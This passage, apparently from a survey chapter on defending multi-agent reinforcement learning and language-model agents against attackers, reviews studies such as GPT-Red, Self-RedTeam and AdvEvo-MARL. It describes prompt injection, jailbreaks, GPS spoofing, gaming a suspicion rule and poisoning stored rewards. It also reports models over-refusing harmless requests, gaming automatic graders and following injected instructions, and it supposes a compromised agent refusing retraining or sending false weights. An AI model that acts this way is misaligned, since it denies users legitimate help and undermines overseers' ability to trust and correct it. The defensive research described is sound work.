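Xue and colleagues deal with the circling by keeping old opponents. Their method maintains growing sets of attackers and filters, plays every attacker against every filter, and records the average returns in a table. It then solves the table as a small game, which gives a probability for using each filter and each attacker. Next it trains a new attacker against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers. It adds both to their sets, fills in the missing entries and solves the table again. Training stops when it no longer produces a useful new attacker or filter.

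The jamming example shows why this process settles. At first the drone flies north and the attacker jams the north, so no parcels arrive. The drone's best reply is to fly south, and the attacker's best reply to that is to jam the south. The table now holds both routes and both attacks, and a parcel arrives whenever the route and the attack differ. In the solution, each side chooses by tossing a fair coin, and half the parcels arrive. The process ends there because neither side can gain from a further reply. In the simple loop, the drone would have forgotten the northern route every time it learned the southern one. As before, randomising helps only if the attacker can't see the drone's coin toss.

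The gains in the experiments were modest. Compared with a single trained filter, the mixture raised the expected return by about 2% and 11% in the two predator tasks and by 9% and 8% in two StarCraft battles. It also slightly reduced the losses in two traffic-junction tasks. With two compromised agents in teams of four, the gains were 2% and 8%. Xue and colleagues assume that the malicious agents don't coordinate, which is a weaker threat than a single attacker controlling several agents, the case security engineers usually plan for.

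A population of attackers covers only the kinds of attack its members have discovered. If every attacker starts from the same network and trains with the same algorithm, a set of twenty may contain only variations of one attack. The table also grows with the product of the two sets' sizes, so twenty attackers and twenty filters need 400 match-ups, each averaged over many episodes.

### Beliefs about who is compromised

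Li and colleagues address caution and distrust by updating the prior over honest and hostile types as the episode unfolds. Their objective averages over the possible types, weighted by their probability given the history so far, p(φ | h). An agent therefore cooperates fully until it sees a teammate behave oddly, for example by flying in circles, and then plans around that teammate.

Bayes' rule supplies the update. Suppose a drone starts with a 10% suspicion of a colleague, that compromised drones make an odd manoeuvre in half of all steps, and that honest ones do so in 5%. After one odd manoeuvre the suspicion is

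(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%,

and after a second it is 92%. Eight normal steps in a row then bring it back below 10%. This is much better than permanent suspicion, but an honest drone that has dodged two birds spends several steps as an outcast. An attacker can also game the rule. If it makes odd manoeuvres in only 5% of steps, its behaviour looks exactly like an honest drone's and the suspicion never moves, though it can still save its few deviations for the moment of landing.

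Real agents can't apply Bayes' rule directly because they don't know each other's policies. Li and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the belief from the agent's own history, using the simulator's record of who was compromised as the correct answer. They prove that, as episode length approaches infinity, belief-based policies do at least as well against the worst-case attacker as policies that use only the prior. The proof relies on the beliefs converging to the truth, which may not happen in a short episode or against an attacker that behaves well until the end.

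The tests covered a small matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In each episode, the attacker controlled one agent. After training, the researchers froze the team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn, with five random seeds. In all three tasks, the belief-based teams came close to the best return possible under attack and matched an idealised team that knew who was compromised. Without an attack, they did as well as ordinary teams. Averaged over a wider set of threats, including random behaviour and noisy observations, their returns were higher than those of the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

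The replays help explain the StarCraft gap. In a robust team without beliefs, the compromised marine advanced, and two half-injured teammates mistook this for help. They pulled back to lure the enemy, which left a weaker marine exposed, and the enemy killed it immediately. The belief-based team kept its formation. Its injured marines retreated, a healthy one moved up to shield them, and all three fired at the same target.

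These results are strong when one agent is compromised for the whole episode. Li and colleagues regard several attackers, or an attacker that comes and goes, as straightforward extensions. That may be optimistic for the beliefs about which agents are compromised. With up to three compromised agents among ten, there are 176 possibilities to track instead of 11, and if an agent can change sides, earlier evidence about it becomes outdated.

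### Training without an attacker

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* drops the attacker from training. Its method, MIR3, rests on the observation that a compromised agent does most of its damage through other agents' reactions. If honest agents react less to what they see, sabotage spreads less. So MIR3 trains in ordinary episodes and subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

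reward − λ · I(history; action).

The mutual information I measures how much an agent's history determines its action. Suppose a drone turns left and right equally often. If it always copies another drone's last turn, its history fully determines its action and I is one bit. If it copies that turn nine times in ten, I is 0.53 bits, and if it ignores its history, I is zero. The weight λ sets the penalty for each bit. A drone will still use information that increases its reward by more than the penalty, such as a sighting of a tower ahead, but it will stop copying other drones for no particular gain.

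Under certain conditions, the penalised return is a lower bound on an objective that combines the return without an attack and the worst-case return averaged over all choices of compromised agents. Training to raise this bound therefore prepares the team for every choice of compromised agents without simulating each one. But the bound can be loose, and the penalty treats a teammate's misleading turn the same as the sight of the tower.

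The tests used six StarCraft tasks and a task in which ten robots had to gather at one point. MIR3 trained without attackers but withstood them better than methods that trained against them, including in battles with two compromised marines. It also added little training time. In the gathering task, ordinary training took 0.61 seconds per epoch, MIR3 took 0.63, and the methods with explicit attackers took between 1.57 and 2.82. The researchers then transferred the policies to ten small wheeled robots in a two-metre arena, a hardware test that few studies in this area reach. MIR3's average reward there was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. Under the ordinary policy, which had held up in simulation, several robots could not gather at all.

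The results are sensitive to the choice of λ. On one StarCraft map, values up to 0.0005 improved robustness and even slightly improved performance without an attack. Above that, both collapsed because the agents could no longer use their histories at all. A firm would have to find the right value for its own task, most naturally by attacking the team and measuring the results, so tuning would still require an attacker. The paper also concedes that when there are only one or two possible threats, training against them directly may work better.

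### Small lies about the world

Instead of controlling a member's actions, the attacker may leave every policy intact and falsify what the agents observe. The usual model is a bounded perturbation, in which the attacker may change each number in an observation by at most ε. This model suits small sensor errors better than completely forged observations, but small changes can be enough for an attack to succeed.

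Ahmed tested this on a warehouse-like problem in which four agents cross an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. Each agent sees only the five-by-five square around it. All four use copies of one policy, so a perturbation that fools the policy fools every agent, and one wrong step can block a corridor for the rest. Without an attack, 95.8% of agents reached their goals. Across 21 attack settings, an average of 73.3% did, though only 2.5% did in the worst setting.

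The remedy adds two penalty terms to ordinary training. The first penalises the change in the policy's action probabilities under the most disruptive perturbation that a search finds within the bound. The second penalises the change under random perturbations, which takes less computation. Ahmed also trained on some perturbed observations, computing the perturbations against a frozen copy of the original policy to avoid the collapse described earlier. For the final policy, Ahmed chose the saved version that did best under attack, because choosing by ordinary reward typically picked an early, fragile version. With these changes, success in the worst setting rose from 2.5% to 59.2%, and success without an attack was 96.7%.

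Training against a frozen attacker seems to risk overfitting. Ahmed's tests partly address this because they used fresh perturbations computed against the defended policy. Under a stronger search with five random starts at ε = 0.3, 68.3% of agents still reached their goals with the defended policy, compared with 42.5% with the ordinary one.

Smoothing adds a further layer. Imagine adding random noise to an observation many times and noting which action the policy picks each time. If one action wins by a wide margin, no small perturbation can change the winner. For noise of standard deviation σ and a winning share p, the winner is safe from any perturbation of total size up to

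R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.1, a share of 90% gives R ≈ 0.128 and a share of 60% only 0.025. Ahmed added a small penalty for narrow margins during training. Success in the worst setting rose to 77.5% on average over three runs, which ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%. Those runs shared one starting policy, so the spread probably understates how much a full repetition would vary.

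The certificate is much weaker than these results. Ahmed's average R was 0.141, measured as a straight-line distance across all 75 inputs. If the attacker spreads its changes evenly, that is about 0.016 per input, whereas the attacks went up to 0.2 and beyond. The certificate also applies only to a policy that takes the noisy vote before each move, and doing so cut success without an attack to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deploys the policy without the vote and treats R as a rough measure of smoothness. Pushing for a large R can also hurt performance. A version trained afterwards to imitate the defended policy under noise had the largest R, 0.207, but got only 57.5% of agents to their goals with no attack, because it ended up in situations missing from the defended policy's demonstrations.

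### Voting on messages

A false message can differ from the true one by any amount, so a bound like ε doesn't help. But the receiver can often assume that most messages are honest. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) bases a defence on that assumption. During training, each agent learns to act on its own observations and a small subset of the messages. Once deployed, the agent runs this policy on every subset of that size and combines the proposed actions.

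Suppose a drone receives five messages, one of them false.

| Messages per subset | Subsets | Subsets without the false message | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

With subsets of two messages, six of the ten exclude the false message. If those six all propose the same action, it wins whatever the other four propose. With subsets of three, six of the ten include the false message, so it can decide the vote by itself.

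A clean majority can still lose the vote if the clean pairs disagree. If three of the six clean pairs propose climbing, the other three propose turning, and all four tainted pairs propose landing, then landing wins. The drone can prevent this by accepting an action only if it gets at least five votes. Only four pairs contain the false message, so at least one clean pair must have proposed any accepted action. For continuous quantities such as speed, taking the median gives similar protection. When six of the ten proposals are clean, the median always lies between the lowest and highest clean ones.

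This guarantee limits the compromised drone's influence but doesn't ensure a good decision. Two messages may not contain enough information to fly safely, and larger subsets provide more information but are more likely to include a false message. With one false message among n, the share of subsets of size k that exclude it is 1 − k/n, so k must be less than half of n for most subsets to be clean. If two of the five messages were false, only 30% of the pairs would be clean, and the drone would have to go back to using one message at a time. The vote also doesn't control how a compromised drone itself flies.

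The paper notes that teams are usually small, so the number of subsets usually is too. But 20 messages have 167,960 subsets of nine. *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes this method, scales it up by voting over a sample of the subsets. The guarantee then holds only with some probability. In this example, 55% of the subsets are clean, so a random sample of 101 has a clean majority about 84% of the time, and a sample of 1,001 about 99.9%.

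### When every message may be false

Voting requires independent sources, which small delivery drones may not have. The drones avoid each other by broadcasting their positions, which they get from onboard satellite receivers. An attacker who spoofs the satellite signal over a neighbourhood can corrupt a drone's own position and all its neighbours' broadcasts at once, leaving no accurate positions to outvote the false ones.

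Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, train drones to cope with false data about nearby traffic. With probability R at each step, an adversary replaces the whole picture of that traffic with a false one, within limits such as 60 metres for each position coordinate and 2 metres per second for speed. Finding the worst false picture normally takes many small search steps, but Zongo and colleagues use a formula instead. It shifts every number by its full limit in whichever direction lowers a network's estimate of how safe the situation is. If the estimate rises by 0.02 for every metre that a neighbour appears further east, and falls by 0.1 for every extra metre per second, the formula moves the neighbour 60 metres west and adds 2 metres per second. This lowers the estimate by 60 × 0.02 +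 2 × 0.1 = 1.4. The formula is accurate when the shifts are small, and 60 metres may not be small for drones that must keep 100 metres apart.

Training with the false pictures uses two penalties. The first discourages the policy from acting differently on the true and false versions of a scene, and the second keeps it close to the original policy when the picture is true. Both were necessary. With the first alone, the drones had many near-collisions even with perfect data, presumably because the policy could most easily treat the two pictures alike by ignoring both.

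In simulated traffic on two crossing routes, drones with the robust policy almost never came within 100 metres of each other until the corruption rate passed about 35%. Those with the ordinary policy did as well up to about 25%, so the gain at moderate rates is smaller than one might expect from the headline. The gain is larger at high rates. At 95%, there were about 5 near-collisions per episode with the robust policy and 18 with the ordinary one.

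Zongo and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss, γR/(1 − γ) · Q · √(2B), where Q is the largest possible value of an action and B measures how differently the policy acts on true and false pictures. With their discount factor γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the bound is about 35 · Q · √(2B). Two values between −Q and Q differ by at most 2Q, so the bound is informative only when B is below about 0.0017.

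The more serious limitation, which Zongo and colleagues acknowledge, is that their adversary decides at random at each step whether to lie, so a false picture is often followed by a true one. Real spoofers keep their story consistent and change it slowly, and the team expects its method's advantage to shrink against such persistent attacks. They also compared the method only with an ordinary policy, so it is unclear whether their formula is better than the slower search or random noise.

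### When the return looks fine

All these defences try to protect the return, but in some teams that is the wrong quantity to monitor. In safety-constrained training, agents learn to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost, incurred by events such as collisions or excessive force, under a limit. An attacker can try to raise this safety cost without reducing the reward.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows that an attack can make a team less safe without lowering its reward. In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, small perturbations to three agents' observations raised one trained team's safety cost from zero to 21.4, while its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. A second team's safety cost rose from 66.1 to 129.8, also with no loss of reward. Anyone monitoring only the reward would have thought both teams were doing slightly better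 than usual. The attack required full access to the agents' networks. It also took into account how the honest agents would try to compensate, which is predictable because agents are trained to respect shared limits.

The paper proves an upper bound on the one-step increase in cost that is proportional to the size of the perturbations and to the square of the number of compromised agents. Measured damage grew more slowly than this bound. For the first team, the cost was 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three.

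Defences against this attack are still only suggestions. The paper proposes comparing the safety cost that the agents' networks predict with the actual cost, and raising an alarm when cost rises while reward stays normal. It also proposes extending the penalties on perturbed observations to several agents at once. Training would also need at least some attackers that are rewarded for raising the safety cost. An attacker rewarded for lowering the team's return would be unlikely to discover this attack, so the team would never practise against it.

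## Training language-model agents against an attacker that also learns

Attackers manipulate language-model agents through text. In a prompt injection, they hide an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email to the courier firm's refund agent. In a jailbreak, they word a harmful request so that the model fails to refuse it. Developers have mostly trained models to resist collections of known attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these collections are small, so a model can overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Self-play replaces the collection with a second language model, which learns to write new attacks while the defender learns to resist them.

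### One round of self-play

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Each round of its training has seven steps:

1. Draw a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Choose the one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and then submit a final version. Only the final version counts.
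4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Score both sides. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Both sides start as capable reasoning models. An attacker that always fails gets the same reward for everything it tries, so it has nothing to learn from, and neither does a defender that never meets a working attack. Wallace and colleagues adapt most of the tasks from exercises that OpenAI already uses to train its models' ordinary skills, so the defender practises resisting attacks while doing the kinds of work it will do for users.

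The validity check enforces the threat model. In a simulator, an attacker could win by changing something that no outsider could reach, such as the search tool or the user's configuration file. Code and language-model judges reject such attacks, along with any that are too long or in the wrong format. For jailbreaks, the check also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form. Attackers still often exploited ambiguous cases in which a harmless answer technically broke a rule and the automatic grader counted the attack as a success. A defender that trains on many such cases learns to satisfy the grader without becoming any safer.

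### Why the defender must finish its task

Suppose the firm gives its refund agent +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. An agent that refuses everything is always safe, so it scores 1. An agent that does its work but falls for 5% of attacks averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training pushes the refund agent towards refusing everything. If the firm also gives +1 for finishing the task and −1 for failing to, the agent that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a working agent that finishes 80% of its tasks averages 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.5.

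*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a related method first released in 2025. One model plays both attacker and defender, and each role reasons privately before writing text the other can see. Half of the starting requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. It wins if the defender gives a harmful answer, and also if the defender refuses a harmless request. A further reward discourages the attacker from making a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful.

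In a comparison with Self-RedTeam, the safety-training method LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama 3.1 model but caused severe over-refusal, reducing the share of harmless test requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. When trained with Self-RedTeam instead, the model answered about 95% of them.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues support self-play with an argument from game theory. A judge gives the defender a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and at least 0 for any other safe answer. The attacker's objective is to minimize this reward. By their theorem, if the two policies reach an equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

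The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing its policy, so the defender's reward must already be −1. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, which earns 0, and this contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

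"Safe" here means that the judge, a fallible model, considers the answer safe. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. For such a model, the same reasoning guarantees only that the average reward on every prompt is at least 0. If safe answers to some prompt earn 0.5, the defender could answer it unsafely one time in three and still average 0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one.

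Their results fall well short of that end point. They trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the share of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful answer fell from 74.2% to 37.2% on the hardest benchmark and from 16.9% to 8.0% on another. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 95%, comes from undisguised requests to a Llama model, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. By the end of training, the defenders gave harmless answers to nearly all of their own attacker's prompts. But that attacker had only ever sent one message, and an outside attacker that planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

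The study's comparisons are better evidence for self-play than the theorem is. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. A defender trained on fixed attacks still gave harmful answers to 50.5% of requests on the hardest benchmark, compared with 37.2% after self-play, although the two methods tied at about 10% on another benchmark.

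Self-play alone also made the model a worse assistant. It lowered the rate on the hardest benchmark to 27.2%, but a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on 21.0% of ordinary requests, down from 36.9%. Mixing in examples of normal conversation raised that share to 38.1% but gave up some of the safety, so the rate on the hardest benchmark ended at 37.2%.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI applied the same idea on a far larger scale. It trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

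Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto one narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths fixed this, because it rewards the attacker for finding each model's weakness. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, so the attacker had not found one trick that beat them all. Training also showed little sign of the cycling that occurs with smaller policies. In a controlled experiment, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every saved version of the defender.

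OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a copy of a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 did not learn alongside this attacker. For at least one set of these attacks, OpenAI used the weaker half for training and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 benefited from self-play indirectly, because training against other defenders had made GPT-Red's attacks stronger.

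In an exercise based on the competition and held out of training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeeded on average 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the three versions of the model. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also found that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

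GPT-5.6 did much worse on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues had held out the strongest attacks, one dataset from each broad kind of task, and all agentic coding tasks. On these tests the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, and attacks chosen for their strength are not typical of everyday use, but a determined attacker would look for them. Even the lower attack success rate of about 3.8% matters to a firm that receives a lot of email. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that this rate lets a sizable number of attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

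OpenAI used the same approach for its next major model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further gains. On OpenAI's indirect-injection test, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an eighteenfold drop in failures. A test by the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions and measured the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, roughly a threefold drop. The two tests measure different things, but Gray Swan's is the better guide to how the model handles attackers who don't write like GPT-Red.

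GPT-Red's many defenders each face the attacker alone, so none of them has to decide whether to believe another agent on its team. The system card includes one test with messages from other agents. OpenAI gave a model a browsing task and let it find a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the board was outside the task, so a model can reasonably ignore it altogether, whereas a refund agent can't ignore the agent on its team that reads the customers' emails. OpenAI says its measurements don't cover communication between agents that work for the same user in its coding tool, although it has seen such agents communicate in internal testing.

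### Training the team together

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a team of defenders that work on a problem together while other models attack them. Each defender is a separate copy of Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The method first fine-tunes the attackers on about 4,000 examples to give them a head start, then trains attackers and defenders at the same time. This joint training is a language-model version of the max-min training used for small policies.

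The attackers earn a reward when the team's final output is harmful. The defenders' reward depends on both the final output and each agent's own response. A reward based only on the final output would reinforce an unsafe response that another agent corrected, because the final output would be harmless.

For each defender, safety s is +1 or −1 and task success t is +1 or −1. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the total is

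R = α·s + β·t.

Pan and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.5 for the first half of training and swap the two weights for the second half.

| Defender's result | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The swap is meant to recover task performance once the agents have learned to be safe. But late in training, it also makes an unsafe correct answer earn more than a safe wrong one. The study doesn't test other schedules, so it is unclear how much the swap reduces safety.

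### Comparing each agent with its group

To decide which responses to reinforce, Pan and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each agent's own:

advantage of agent k = r_k − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n.

Suppose that in the first half of training, two defenders give safe, correct responses and a third gives an unsafe but correct one. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which average 0.83. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, so training reinforces the first two responses and discourages the third.

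This rule compares agents on the same team within one attempt, whereas the single-agent rule described earlier compares several attempts at the same task. An agent alone in its group always has an advantage of zero, because its own reward is the group average, so a lone attacker would learn nothing from its rewards. If all three defenders are unsafe and wrong, which is the team's worst possible result, each earns −1.5 but again has an advantage of zero, so the team gets no signal to change.

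The rule can also reward the wrong agent. Suppose the first defender sends a message that is scored as safe and correct but misleads the other two defenders into unsafe responses. The rewards are 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the advantages are 1.33, −0.67 and −0.67, so training reinforces the misleading message. Scoring the team's final output should help, but not if every defender's reward includes the same team score, because subtracting the average reward cancels it.

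Training was nonetheless steadier with the group average, and the defenders held the attackers to lower rewards. Without it, performance became erratic and declined late in training, and the defenders' responses became about 13% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as excess caution. The study doesn't try running each task several times and comparing an agent with its own other attempts, which would preserve the signal when the whole team fails.

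### Trained-in safety or an inspector

The tests put three agents in one of three layouts. In a chain, each agent sees only the message from the one before it. In a tree, two agents talk to each other and a third summarises their discussion into an answer. In the fully connected layout, all three agents exchange messages with each other. The attacks turned one agent malicious, corrupted messages between agents, or corrupted the user's request. Pan and colleagues ran the last two attacks on three sets of problems, which, together with the first attack, makes seven conditions for each layout.

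They also tested two defences that need no training. The first is an instruction to every agent to check its inputs before responding. The second is an inspector, a separate agent that reads all messages and corrects malicious ones. The table shows averages over the seven conditions for the 7-billion-parameter models. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate, here the share of cases that end in a harmful output, and the second is the contagion rate.

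| Layout | Untrained team | Untrained team with inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5% / 23.1% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 2.1% / 4.6% |
| Tree | 28.4% / 25.8% | 6.3% / 12.7% | 2.8% / 7.4% |
| Fully connected | 30.8% / 50.3% | 8.6% / 33.0% | 6.3% / 27.0% |

Training did better on average than a single inspector in every layout, but the inspector achieved most of the same improvement without training. In the chain, the inspector cut the attack success rate by about 14 percentage points, and AdvEvo-MARL cut it by about 16. Asking each agent to check its own inputs was much less reliable and sometimes worse than doing nothing. In the tree with one malicious agent, these self-checks raised the attack success rate for the larger models from 16.83% to 38.61%.

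AdvEvo-MARL had a lower attack success rate than the inspector in 37 of the 42 direct comparisons across both model sizes, a higher rate in four, and the same rate in one. Three of the four comparisons where the inspector did better used the fully connected layout. With corrupted messages and competition mathematics problems, for example, attacks on the smaller models succeeded in 3.33% of cases with the inspector and 6.73% with AdvEvo-MARL. That set has only 60 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

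The inspector had a clearer advantage in containing a malicious agent in the chain. For the smaller models, contagion there was 2.23% with an inspector and 35.64% after training. The malicious agent is one of three, or 33%, so the second figure could mean that it misbehaved nearly every time and the other two rarely did. An inspector can correct the malicious agent's own messages, but training the other agents can't.

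Contagion stayed high in the fully connected layout even after training. Pan and colleagues write that their models keep it below 35% in all settings, but their results show 50.42% for the smaller models and 45.22% for the larger ones, both with corrupted messages on the mathematics problems. In the first case only 6.73% of final outputs were harmful, so the agents usually recovered before answering. That is reassuring if only the answer matters, but much less so if the agents can issue refunds or send emails along the way, since recovering later doesn't undo those actions.

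An inspector adds running costs and a single point of failure, while training costs more at the start and requires access to the models' weights. A firm could use both, but the study didn't test the combination. The choice of model may matter more than either, since an untrained team of GPT-4o-mini agents in the fully connected layout had attack success rates of at most 1.14% and contagion of at most 2.43%, far below the trained Qwen teams' figures.

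Other comparisons also support training the team jointly against a learning attacker. With a malicious agent in the team, attack success was 12% lower than after training against a fixed pool of attacks, and also 12% lower than after training each defender separately. With corrupted messages or requests, training against the learning attacker was only marginally better than training against the fixed pool. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 3% for the smaller models and rose slightly for the larger ones.

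However, the final tests used published attack methods rather than a new attacker trained against the finished team. Experiments with small policies showed how much performance can fall against a newly trained attacker, and nobody has yet ruled out a similar drop for this team.

### Training without a central trainer

Joint training normally requires one computer system to collect every agent's messages and update every model, which is awkward if the agents belong to different companies. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a distributed alternative on teams that contained a compromised agent.

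Before any training, the study measured how much damage one compromised agent could do. All the agents ran Qwen3-8B, but the compromised one ran a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. In nine teams of two to eight agents, replacing one agent with this copy raised the share of harmful outputs by 14 to 32 percentage points. The study focused on two four-agent teams, a chain and a hierarchy. In the chain, the share rose from 17.61% to 42.77%. In the hierarchy, where three analysts report to a fourth agent that writes the answer, it rose from 19.50% to 52.83%.

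The damage was greatest when the compromised agent proposed the first solution in the chain or wrote the final answer in the hierarchy. At any other position in the chain, the rate stayed between 18.87% and 20.75%. Chen and colleagues trained every role because defenders usually don't know which agent an attacker will take over.

Their method is ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way of solving one optimisation problem in several places at once. Each agent i has its own copy x_i of a small set of trainable weights and its own training loss f_i. Each round has three updates:

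- x_i becomes the x that minimises f_i(x) + (ρ/2)·(x − z + u_i)²
- z becomes the average of all the x_i + u_i
- u_i becomes u_i + x_i − z

The first update trains each agent's copy of the weights locally, with a penalty for moving far from the group's shared weights z. The second combines the copies. The third adds up how far each copy has differed from z over the rounds, and this total is used to correct the next round.

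An example with a single weight shows why the correction matters. Let agent 1's loss be ½(x − 2)² and agent 2's be 1.5(x − 8)². The sum of the two losses is smallest at x = 6.5, closer to 8 because agent 2's loss rises faster. With ρ = 1 and everything starting at 0, z goes through 3.5, 5.13, 5.88 and 6.22 on its way to 6.5. If u_i stays at zero, so that the agents only train and average, z settles at 5.6 because plain averaging gives agent 2's steeper loss too little influence.

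The safety experiments had the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs from the four-agent teams with one compromised member.

| Training | Chain | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.77 | 52.83 |
| Each agent separately | 41.51 | 34.59 |
| Averaging without the correction | 42.14 | 37.11 |
| Full ADMM | 25.16 | 26.42 |
| Central trainer | 25.79 | 25.16 |

The results of full ADMM and the central trainer differed by at most two of the 159 test prompts. After training with either method, the compromised teams still produced more harmful outputs than untrained honest teams. The gain was also much smaller in a compromised chain of three agents, at 3.14 points with ADMM and 5.03 with a central trainer.

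The four-agent teams became more cautious as well. After training, the chain refused 10.4% of harmless requests, up from 6.4%, and the hierarchy refused 13.6%, up from 8.4%, even though the training included ordinary questions to discourage such refusals. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed.

The researchers ran each request several times, scored the results, and trained each agent to prefer its messages from successful runs to those from failed ones. No attacker learned during this training. The researchers retrained the compromised agent along with the rest, so part of the improvement probably comes from repairing it. An attacker who really controlled an agent could refuse the retraining, or send back false weights, which the averaging step would pass on to every other agent.

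## Protecting shared training from poisoned rewards, data and updates

An attacker can poison a team's training by changing the rewards in a stored dataset, replacing whole trajectories or people's judgements of them, or sending false updates, such as false weights, while agents learn together. Unlike hijacking a drone in flight, poisoning can do harm long after the attacker has left, because drones the attacker never controlled carry out the harmful policy.

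Tampering with rewards, trajectories or updates gives an attacker different powers. Changing a reward leaves the record of what happened intact but makes the agent learn the wrong thing from it. Replacing a trajectory can hide that something ever happened. Sending a false update doesn't require changing any data, and the receiver usually can't check the update because agents share updates to keep their raw trajectories private.

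### False rewards in a stored log

Suppose the firm's drones learn offline, meaning from a log of past flights rather than from new ones. Each record holds the state, both drones' actions and a reward for each drone. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can change only the rewards in such a log. The attacker tries to make the agents learn a particular policy while changing the rewards as little as possible in total.

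The attacker chooses an action for each agent and makes it strictly dominant, meaning that it appears to earn more than any other action whatever the other agents do. An agent can have only one strictly dominant action, and any agent that avoids clearly inferior actions will take it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agents use. Making the chosen actions an ordinary equilibrium would be less reliable, because a game can have several equilibria and the agents might settle on a different one.

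In the two-drone game from earlier, for example, the team's true reward is 10 for (A, A), 0 for (A, B), 5 for (B, A) and 6 for (B, B). An attacker who wants the worst outcome, (A, B), changes only the records of that pair. In the poisoned log below, the first number in each cell is agent 1's recorded reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 does A | Agent 2 does B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does A | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
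| Agent 1 does B | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

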